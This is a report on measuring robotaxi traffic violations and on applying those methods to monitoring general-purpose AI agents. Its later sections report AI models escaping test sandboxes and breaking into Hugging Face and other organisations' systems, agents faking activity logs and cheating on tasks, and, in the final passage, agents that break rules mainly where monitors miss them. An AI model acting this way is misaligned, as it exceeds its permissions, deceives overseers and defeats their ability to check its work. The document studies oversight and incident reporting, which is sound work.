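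### Turning a rule into a condition

A computer can do the counting if someone rewrites the rule as a condition on things that sensors measure. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, did this for several Chinese highway rules. Under their version of the following-distance rule, a car is in breach when:

*(speed > 100 km/h and gap < 100 m) or (speed ≤ 100 km/h and gap < 50 m)*

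A program could apply this to a recorded drive as follows:

1. Find the periods when the car was on a highway with another vehicle ahead in its lane.
2. Read the speed and the gap at each moment.
3. Test the condition. At 110 km/h with a gap of 80 m the car is in breach, but at 95 km/h with the same gap it complies.
4. Join consecutive moments of breach into one episode, so that ten seconds of data recorded ten times a second don't count as 100 breaches.
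5. Divide by the exposure. If the car followed others for 40 minutes and was too close for two of them, in four episodes, it was in breach 5% of the time, or six times per hour of following.

One problem with the condition is that another driver can put a car in breach. If a car is keeping a 120 m gap at 110 km/h and someone pulls in 60 m ahead, the car is immediately in breach, because the condition allows no time to drop back. The condition also requires a 50 m gap at 20 km/h, so nearly every driver in a traffic jam would be in breach.

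Ma and colleagues report "active" violations separately from the overall compliance rate. In simulations based on recorded highway traffic, their software raised compliance from 13.85% to 84.46% and cut active violations to zero. Other vehicles presumably forced the car into the remaining violations, which a single combined rate would have counted against the software.

Some rules also need numerical thresholds that aren't in the law. Ma and colleagues allow a car six seconds on a lane line, and treat a lane change as unsafe if a relevant vehicle in the next lane is within 14 m or 2.3 seconds of a collision. They based these thresholds on statistics. Stricter thresholds would raise the measured violation rate even if the driving stayed the same, so a regulator comparing companies would have to set the same thresholds for all of them.

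Stop signs raise the same problem. A program could check that the car's speed reaches zero before the stop line, but speed readings are slightly noisy, so it would need a cut-off above zero. A cut-off of 0.1 mph might reject genuine stops, while one of 2 mph would accept a slow roll. The program would also need a way to detect an officer waving traffic through.

California's exception for safety, which also applies to driverless cars under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, is even harder to program. A program can detect that a car crossed a double yellow line, but a person may have to judge whether crossing it made anyone safer. One solution is to have people review a random sample of the flagged breaches, then publish the breach rate with and without the justified ones.

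### Deriving the conditions from legal text

Writing every rule by hand is slow, and the work has to be redone when the law changes. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do much of this work for Chinese traffic law. They split five legal documents into 310 provisions and drew up 227 tags for features of a traffic scene, such as a T-intersection or a work zone. The model assigned each provision the tags that must be present for it to apply. When a car enters a scene, the system retrieves every provision whose tags are all present, and the model turns each one into actions the car must or must not take.

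The model needed special training for the matching step. Without it, about four in five of the tags it assigned were wrong, often because it relied on which things usually occur together. For example, it would tag a provision as applying to intersections or crosswalks just because the provision mentioned traffic lights. After training, it found 95% of the correct tags, and about 76% of the tags it assigned were correct.

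The remaining tagging errors could bias a violation count. An unnecessary tag makes a provision apply in too few scenes, so a monitor would miss violations, while a missing tag makes it apply in too many, which would produce false alarms. Since the model added wrong tags more often than it omitted correct ones, a monitor that used the model's tags unchecked would probably miss more violations than it falsely reported.

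### A field test with 20 driving systems

Jian and colleagues tried their monitor at a national autonomous driving competition in China. Twenty driving systems from leading research institutions drove real cars on real roads, while software added virtual vehicles and pedestrians to the traffic. The monitor, a device in the car's boot, received data on the movements of the car and the virtual traffic and compared them with the legal requirements. Experts checked its results and found them accurate.

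More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at intersections without signals, and pedestrians at marked crosswalks. Seventeen broke lane-marking rules by crossing double yellow lines, changing lanes across solid white lines or straddling a dashed line for too long. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems treat other road users as physical objects to avoid, without representing who has priority.

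The 85% is the share of systems that broke the rule, which is different from the share of occasions on which they broke it. If every system has the same violation rate v and meets the rule on n independent occasions, the expected share with at least one breach is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. A share of 85% would then imply the following rates:

| Occasions per system | Violation rate per occasion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
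| 5 | 32% |
| 15 | 12% |

Even the lowest of these would be alarming on ordinary streets, but the researchers designed the course's 15 scenarios to induce violations, using road markings and virtual vehicles that moved when the car approached. The systems were also research entries in a competition, not commercial robotaxis, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a Waymo or Zoox breaks the same rules.

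The virtual traffic also made monitoring easier, because the software had the exact position of each virtual pedestrian. On a real street, a monitor might depend on what the car's own sensors and software recognise, so it could miss violations caused by perception errors. If a car fails to recognise a construction zone, as some Waymos did in 2026, its log may show an ordinary open lane and no breach.

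Jian and colleagues also attached legal requirements to digital maps of more than 1,500 km of road in nine US and Chinese robotaxi regions. An analyst could use such a map to find out that a car had passed a stop sign even if the car had not detected the sign. To check temporary closures, the analyst would also need the road agency's records.

### What a human benchmark requires

Jian and colleagues based their scenarios on places where people often break the rules, but they report no results for human drivers on the same course. The 85% could therefore be much worse than human performance or fairly close to it. To compare robotaxis with people, researchers need human violation rates for the same breaches, counted in the same way.

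| Method | What it can count | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light camera | Vehicles that enter after the light turns red | Cities often choose sites with many violations |
| Speed camera | Vehicles that exceed the limit by a set margin | Drivers who know the site slow down, and small excesses go uncounted |
| Roadside observer | Any breach that a person can see, along with compliance | Short observation periods and differences in judgement |
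| Instrumented car | A volunteer's driving over weeks or months | Volunteers know that someone is recording them |

To turn a camera's count of violations into a rate, researchers must divide it by the number of vehicles that could have broken the rule. A driver stuck behind a car stopped at a red light cannot run the light, so dividing by all the traffic through the intersection would make drivers look more law-abiding than they are, especially on congested streets.

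The fairest comparison would use the same fixed cameras to record robotaxis and human drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robotaxis have 500 opportunities a day to run a red light at a group of intersections, and that human drivers do so in one of every 1,000 such opportunities. Over 60 days the robotaxis would have 30,000 opportunities and, at the human rate, would run about 30 red lights. If the cameras recorded only ten, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The cameras would also have to identify robotaxis reliably, perhaps by number plate.

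A human benchmark doesn't replace the legal standard. If people rolled through 30% of stop signs and robotaxis through 20%, the robotaxis would comply more often than human drivers but would still break the law at one stop sign in five.

### California's new operating reports

Until 2026, California's main record of driving that did not end in a crash was the annual disengagement report, which listed the times a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), these reports covered testing but not driving under deployment permits, such as Waymo's paid service. The department also cautions that it did not design the reports to compare companies.

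Companies and others had complained that disengagement reports included routine events with no bearing on safety. The department accepted this argument, as California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains, and replaced them with reports on specific failures of the driving system. For fully driverless cars, three other reports matter more:

| Report | What companies must count | Testing | Paid robotaxi service |
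|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage | Miles each car drives with its ADS engaged | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | A speed drop of at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph), with braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Monthly | Not required |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a travel lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely | Monthly | Quarterly |

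Researchers could use the mileage reports to calculate notices of noncompliance per mile, but not violations per occasion.

Hard braking is not itself a violation, and may be the right response when a child runs into the road. Companies must report what kind of object the system perceived, including "no recognized object", so an analyst could use the reports to look for unnecessary braking like that of the Cruise and Zoox cars. But the reports leave out paid service, where most robotaxi driving takes place, and all streets with speed limits below 35 mph.

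In the immobilisation reports, companies must give the time, the place, how long the car was stopped and how it was moved. They must also say whether it was on rail tracks, blocked an emergency vehicle or fire station, or interfered with an emergency scene. If several of a company's cars stall within 50 metres of each other and block a lane, the company must report that too.

How many stalls get reported depends largely on how companies interpret the definition. In San Francisco's December 2025 power cut, people retrieved 63 cars by hand. If only those cars had met the definition, a report would have covered about 4% of that day's stalls. A car that blocks an ambulance for five minutes and then drives off after advice from a remote assistant does not clearly qualify. But the California DMV rules list "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways of clearing the lane, so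 one company might report such a stop while another leaves it out.

The regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, set 26 August as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. The DMV should therefore have had data from both by early December. News outlets do not seem to have reported any figures by then, although the department may have posted some on its own site. The reporting rules set deadlines for companies to send their data to the DMV but no date for publishing it.

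The state's Public Utilities Commission shows that quick publication is possible. By late November, Hubbard could report from the commission's data that Waymo had completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September.

### Who should hold the logs

None of California's three operating reports contains a violation rate. The best data for calculating one are in the cars' logs, which the companies hold. California requires robotaxis to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies to keep that data for three years. The requirement does not apply when a car runs a red light without hitting anything.

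Under the California DMV deployment rules, the DMV can still demand information about a suspected traffic violation after a police notice, a credible report from the public or a post on a public platform. It can ask for video, the software version and every other incident of the same type. A company that doesn't respond, or gives misleading information, risks losing its permit. But the DMV has to suspect a violation before it can use these powers, and the company has to have kept the data.

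A practical arrangement would leave the logs with the companies but give the regulator control of the measurement. The regulator would define the rules and thresholds, and each company would run the same monitoring program on its logs and report how often each rule applied and how often its cars broke it. An independent auditor would then check the original video from randomly chosen periods of driving, including periods in which the program had found no breaches. If regulators instead required companies to hand over all their logs, a state agency would struggle to store and search them, and a leak would expose the movements of many thousands of people. Leaving everything to the companies would be no better, as Cruise's incomplete crash reports showed.

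The auditor's program should be separate from the one that drives the car. Ma and colleagues use their monitor both to detect violations and to correct the car's path. This is a sensible way to prevent violations, but if the monitor contains a wrong speed limit, the car will follow that limit and the monitor will record no speeding violation.

Privacy is a good reason to restrict access to raw logs. Exact times and coordinates can reveal where a passenger lives or which clinic they visited, and the cameras film people who never chose to use the service. California makes companies either tell passengers what personal information they collect beyond what the car needs to drive safely, or anonymise that information. But the California DMV's definition of personal information covers only passengers and the car's owner or lessee, so it doesn't protect pedestrians. A published total, such as seven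 breaches in two million red lights, would identify nobody, and auditors could view the underlying video under confidentiality rules.

The trade-secret objection also applies more to raw data than to totals. Competitors could learn from detailed logs what a car's sensors detect and how its software plans a manoeuvre. A violation rate for each software version would also help rivals, as Tesla has argued that crash details would. But passengers and other road users have an interest in those rates too, and a company can publish how often its cars run red lights without revealing how the cars recognise the lights.

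In the consultation on California's rules, companies also argued that sending the state their crash reports from elsewhere would be burdensome and irrelevant to safety. The DMV limited the requirement to crashes in California, according to the California DMV statement. The companies' claim of irrelevance is weak when cars in different states share software. A violation rate that covered only California would have missed the warning from Phoenix, where Waymos entered closed freeway lanes a month before others did so in the Bay Area.

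## What carries over to monitoring general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent uses software to carry out many kinds of task for a user, such as editing code, booking travel or updating a company's customer records. It does this mostly through tool calls, steps in which it operates another program. Like a robotaxi, it works under rules without a person approving every step, and it can break a rule without doing visible damage. But few outsiders see an agent at work, whereas a pedestrian can watch a robotaxi run a red light.

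Some of the best-documented violations happened during testing in 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

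### Public databases of AI incidents

The public databases depend mainly on news reports and submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face break-in as *Incident 1604*, which suggests that the database holds roughly 1,600 incidents. These involve AI of every kind, so the total is of little use for judging agents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), for example, mentions patrol robots that warded off homeless people and a helpline chatbot that told people with eating disorders to diet.

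The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news and uses AI to summarise them. The monitor has at least two records of the break-in. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) dates from July. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), from August, covers it again together with the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Anyone counting records would count the break-in twice and treat the separate events in the August record as one.

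When many agents make the same mistake, it is hard to decide how many failures to count. According to the news site Mission Local, an independent investigation found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, which could count as one incident or 700 violations. The same problem arose when seven Waymo cars entered a closed lane in one day. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures as an open question.

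### What the law requires companies to report

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, under California's definition | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
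| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | In force since August, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems |

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. Under SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues set out, four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and this leads to death or injury.
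- A catastrophic risk causes harm. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

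A state emergency services official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not meet it either. If NHTSA had applied a similar standard to robotaxis, it would not have learned of most of the crashes in its files, or of the school bus incidents. Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles without a fatal crash were too few to show that it had a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. For the same reason, a year without a report under SB 53 would be weak evidence that agents obey their rules.

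The public would not see the reports anyway, because the law exempts them from public-records requests and provides instead for an annual anonymised summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The emergency services office does not appear to have released a summary or a count by early December. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These risk assessments are useful to the state, but they don't show how often something has gone wrong.

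New York will ask for little more. IRMI, a risk management publisher, lists four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of these items covers how much the model was used. But the state will accept reports from the public as well as from developers, which gives it something like Austin's complaint log.

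The EU's Article 73 requires reports of deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Forkast reports that the EU has moved the requirements for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It is unclear how many reports Article 73 will produce before those dates. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. US federal law does not require reports of incidents involving internal models, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

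These systems have gaps partly because of their purpose. The European Commission describes Article 73 as a way to detect risks early, ensure accountability and allow quick action, and NHTSA similarly designed its crash reports to find defects. Such reports can prompt a regulator to act, but they can't show whether agents are breaking rules more or less often than before.

### The figures companies publish

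AI companies have their own monitors. Sidhu and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which fast automated filters screen a model's inputs and outputs. Slower programs examine what the filters flag, and others periodically search stored logs for anything the filters missed. This should allow companies to publish regular counts of violations, but none of the large developers appears to do so.

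Anthropic did publish both the number of incidents and the number of test runs. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs.

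Because Anthropic published the number of runs, readers can see how common the problem was in those tests, but neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use. Anthropic had told the models to break into a fictional target and had incorrectly told them that they had no internet access. The tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

### Four times the records, half the violation rate

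Without such figures, a rising count can be badly misleading. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1 million tasks in one quarter and break a certain rule in 2 of every 10,000. The company detects and records 10% of the violations. In the next quarter, it has twice as many tasks, a better model and a much better monitor.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 2 million |
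| Violations per 10,000 tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Violations | 200 | 200 |
| Share detected | 10% | 40% |
| Records | 20 | 80 |

The number of records quadruples while the violation rate halves. Dividing by the number of tasks does not solve the problem, because records per million tasks still double, from 20 to 40. An analyst also has to correct for detection, as in the formula for turning robotaxi violations into records. Dividing records by the detection rate gives 200 violations in the first quarter (20 ÷ 10%) and 200 in the second (80 ÷ 40%). Because the second quarter had twice as many tasks, the rate fell from 200 to 100 violations per million tasks.

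The answer depends heavily on how well the company knows its detection rate. If the monitor caught only 20% of violations in the second quarter, there were 400 of them, and the violation rate did not change. If it caught 60%, there were about 133, and the rate fell by two-thirds. A company that improves its monitoring should run the old monitor and the new one on the same logs for a while. It could then use the ratio of the two counts to adjust the earlier figures.

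### Exposure

Researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate, but not those of its competitors, because Waymo published its mileage. AI developers know how many tasks their agents do and could publish the total without revealing what any customer asked for. None of the three reporting laws appears to require them to do so.

It is less obvious what to count for AI agents, because one task may be a single email and another a day of programming. Suppose a company's agents take on longer jobs, so the average task rises from 20 actions to 100, and violations per task double. Violations per action would then fall by 60%. A customer deciding whether to give an agent a job would want to know the rate per task, while a website receiving the agent's requests would care more about the rate per action. Waymo's miles and rides diverged in the same way in 2026, though by much less.

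The best denominator for any rule is the number of times it applied. For example, a rule against using passwords that the user did not provide applies only when the agent comes across one. Anthropic's figure is close to this, because Anthropic reviewed only runs in which the model could have reached the internet. Counting these occasions requires a program that can recognise them in the logs, but this should be easier in software than on a street, since a database request is already timestamped text.

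### Reporting thresholds

NHTSA's decision in 2025 to stop collecting many minor crash reports made it hard to compare totals from before and after the change. AI incident totals may soon become hard to compare for the opposite reason, because more incidents would have to be reported. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would expand incident reporting and require independent oversight. The recommendations followed "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other platforms. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

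A lower reporting threshold would be an improvement, but the number of reports would jump when it took effect, even if the agents' behavior had not changed. If companies had to mark which reports would have qualified under the old rules, analysts could continue the earlier series alongside the new one.

The thresholds also need to cover attacks and near misses. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the EU's reporting duty depends on harm, so a provider need not report that an attacker took over an agent if the attack caused none of the listed harms. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries routinely record them. Waymo's crash reports likewise contained no cases of a robotaxi entering a closed lane without hitting anyone.

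NHTSA's 30-second window, which stops a company from blaming a human who took over just before a crash, would transfer well to AI agents because people often approve an agent's work at the end without checking it closely. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes code exposing private data, after which a person presses "approve". A report that recorded only the approval would make the agent's mistake look like the person's. They want reports to record how much autonomy the agent was supposed to have and how much it actually had during the incident.

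### Detectors the operator does not control

The school district's cameras revealed the school-bus violations in Austin. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the service that receives its requests, such as a bank, an email provider or a code host. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had detected the activity. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. The organisations had never agreed to monitor anyone's agents, and a small one may keep few logs.

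A company's own automated monitors miss problems as well. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Those incidents were service failures, which customers tend to notice. A customer whose agent breaks a rule to finish a job may be satisfied with the result and not report it.

A company with two independent detectors can estimate how many violations both miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's monitor finds 200 violations involving outside services, and the services themselves report 50. Ten violations appear on both lists, so the monitor caught 20% of those the services reported. If it also caught 20% of all such violations, the total was 200 ÷ 20% = 1,000, five times what the monitor found.

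The calculation assumes that the monitor is no more likely to catch violations that the services noticed than any others. But both will tend to catch the obvious ones, so the true total would probably be higher than 1,000. An auditor could also plant known violations in a copy of the logs and count how many the monitor finds, though planted violations may be cruder than real ones. City officials could not run a comparable test to find out how many stalled robotaxis their residents failed to report.

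### An identifier for agents

Matching the two lists requires a way to tell that both records describe the same agent. Robotaxis have number plates, so parking officers could ticket empty cars and Austin could mail its school-bus tickets to Waymo. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it could say that the attacker behaved like an AI agent but not whose agent it was. OpenAI disclosed that on 21 July.

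Agents are harder to identify than cars because they often work through their user's account. The website's operator then can't tell whether the user or the agent pressed a button. One agent may also pass part of a job to another. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected the views of 23 experts, therefore want incident reports to include the identity behind each tool call, whether the agent was using its own permissions or the user's, and who first delegated the task.

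A practical identifier might contain the developer's name, the model version and a random number for the session. A website could quote the number in a complaint, but only the developer could link it to a customer. This would protect privacy better than a permanent identifier that followed a user from site to site. Including the model version would also let outsiders calculate each version's violation rate, which they cannot do with Waymo's public data.

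An agent that had escaped its controls would have little reason to show its identifier, as a getaway driver may remove the plates. Services could refuse unidentified agents, but an agent using a stolen or borrowed human account would still get through. Identifiers would mainly help with agents doing authorised work, which are far more numerous and probably do most of the ordinary rule-breaking. Identifiers would also lead to more complaints, because people who know they are dealing with an agent can blame it, as they do with a Waymo.

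### A human benchmark

Waymo's crash rate became informative once researchers compared it with the rate for human drivers, but there is no such benchmark for its parking tickets. A benchmark for AI agents would need records of how often people at work open files they shouldn't, skip approvals and share passwords, and there is no office equivalent of police crash data. Employers rarely publish such breaches, and many go unnoticed.

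An employer could produce its own human benchmark. If staff and agents use the same customer database, one monitoring program could check both for the same breach, such as opening a record unrelated to the current job. The employer could also assign similar jobs to people and agents at random, so that neither group got the easier ones. Robotaxi researchers have had to adjust for location instead. But staff would need to know about the monitoring, and might behave better because of it.

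Agents are harder to compare with people because they work much faster. No employee could carry out 17,000 actions in a few hours. An agent that breaks rules half as often per action as a person, but takes a hundred times as many actions in a day, will commit 50 times as many violations. Someone deciding whether a person or an agent should do a fixed amount of work needs the rate per action, but a website's security staff have to deal with the total.

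### Checks after a fix

Waymo's school-bus fix shows the risk of taking a company's word that it has solved a problem. The school district could test the claim because it knew the date of the fix and had its own count of later violations. A developer of AI agents can test a fix more thoroughly by giving the corrected model the same task thousands of times.

If a model breaks a rule in one of every 23,500 runs, the rate in Anthropic's tests, a tester would need about 70,500 runs without a violation after a fix to be 95% confident that the true rate was now lower. If the four runs that affected one organisation shared a cause and should count as one, the tester would need about 141,000 runs, as many as Anthropic reviewed. A large developer could manage that, but a customer testing an agent for its own use probably could not.

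A fix can also prevent violations without changing what the system is inclined to do. Closing an accidental route to the internet prevents break-ins this way, just as taking Waymos off freeways kept them out of closed lanes there. Anthropic says it will also work on the behaviour through training. If later tests in a sealed environment produced no break-ins, that would show that the environment was secure, but not whether the model would stop if it reached the internet again.

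More monitoring can uncover more violations, which can make a successful fix look like a failure. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its reviews of stored logs to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It will probably find more violations as a result. The planned outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would be most useful if it covered the monitor's detection rate as well as the incidents.

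### Investigators and blame

Several researchers use aviation as a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to improve the EU's system by separating incident reporting from legal liability and setting up independent investigation authorities. It also argues that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate institutions, as they are in aviation, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Richards and colleagues note that specialist teams investigate air accidents in detail, whereas the AI incident databases have no investigators.

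Investigators can find causes of a robotaxi's mistakes that outside observers can't see. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a remote assistant's wrong answer had sent a Waymo past a school bus in January 2026. A camera on the bus could not have shown this. For an AI agent, similar evidence includes its instructions, reasoning and browsing history. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases lack this material, and recommends that companies keep it and give it to investigators on request.

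The investigation of OpenAI's agents was voluntary, and the company set its limits. According to Mission Local, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. The California DMV had more power over Cruise, because it could demand the video and suspend the company's permits.

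Aviation removes blame from honest reports without excusing people who conceal things, so adopting its approach need not excuse an omission like Cruise's, which left the dragging out of its account. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation rules, which require people to report and protect those who do so honestly. An AI law could likewise protect a company that promptly reports its agent's violation and penalise one that hides it. Anthropic published its three incidents, which suggests that companies will sometimes volunteer such information, but it did so only after a competitor's much larger incident had made the subject impossible to avoid.

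### Where the analogy is weakest

Robotaxis may be too special a case to teach much about monitoring general-purpose agents. They do one job, in public, under a traffic code that everyone can read. An agent may have to follow its user's instructions, an employer's policy, a website's terms and the laws of several countries, and these can conflict. A single "violation rate" for the agent would depend mostly on which rules the analyst chose.

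That is a good argument against a single rate, but it doesn't rule out measuring compliance with particular rules. People could count how often Waymos illegally passed school buses without a complete theory of lawful driving. A regulator could begin with a few rules that apply in nearly all agent work and can be checked by a program, such as using only authorised accounts, getting approval before deleting data, and staying inside the permitted network. These checks wouldn't cover harder questions, such as whether an agent gave a customer misleading advice.

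The mix of tasks also affects how often agents break rules overall. Suppose agents break a rule once in 10,000 coding tasks and ten times in 10,000 web-browsing tasks. If browsing grows from 10% of the work to 50%, the overall rate rises from 1.9 to 5.5 per 10,000, even though the agents are no worse at either. Companies can account for this by publishing a separate rate for each type of task, much as crash researchers compare drivers within the same city. But customers keep finding new uses for agents, and companies can't publish rates for kinds of work that nobody has tried before.

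Models also change quickly. Anthropic's incidents involved three models, which behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. The oldest continued its attack, the second reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Three cases can't establish a trend, but they show why an average over several versions may describe none of them. A popular agent is used so much that, within days of its release, it could reach the 30,000 violation-free occasions needed to show a violation rate below one in 10,000. But for violations as rare as one in 10 million, the next version may arrive before anyone has enough data.

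The privacy of agents' work is a harder problem. An agent reorganising a company's files may have no witnesses, whereas a robotaxi passes thousands of potential ones a day, and the company may not want anyone to know what went wrong. Outside services can't report on an agent that never contacts them. Independent auditors could examine random samples of logs under confidentiality rules, as they could with robotaxi video, but a customer's legal or medical files are more sensitive than most street scenes. Only the customer and the developer will be able to see some of this work.

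Robotaxi records are least useful for monitoring agents that hide what they do. The Waymo in San Bruno made its illegal U-turn in front of a police car, and nothing suggests that its software drives differently when officers are watching. But OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to the METR investigation. The Institute for Law & AI says an earlier METR report found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead.

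Cruise also gave regulators a false account, but the car's video contradicted it. An agent's log is the equivalent of that video, but it may be false too if the agent can alter it. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend storing an agent's records in a form that resists tampering. The most reliable copy would be kept by a separate system that the agent can't write to, and an auditor could compare it with the logs of the services the agent contacted. Auditors shouldn't rely on the agent's description of its work, or on another model's reading of it, because that model may adopt the agent's framing. In Jang's crash study, the model adopted the operators' framing.

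An agent that behaves well only when observed is a bigger problem for tests than for field records, as long as monitoring covers all of its real work in the same way. The agent then has no unmonitored periods to exploit, and it can't predict which sessions an auditor will later examine closely. But if it can tell which actions the monitor is likely to miss, it may break rules mainly with those actions. An auditor who measures the detection rate with planted violations would then overestimate it, and so underestimate the violation rate. Nobody can correct for this from the records alone, because they don't show the violations the agent hid.
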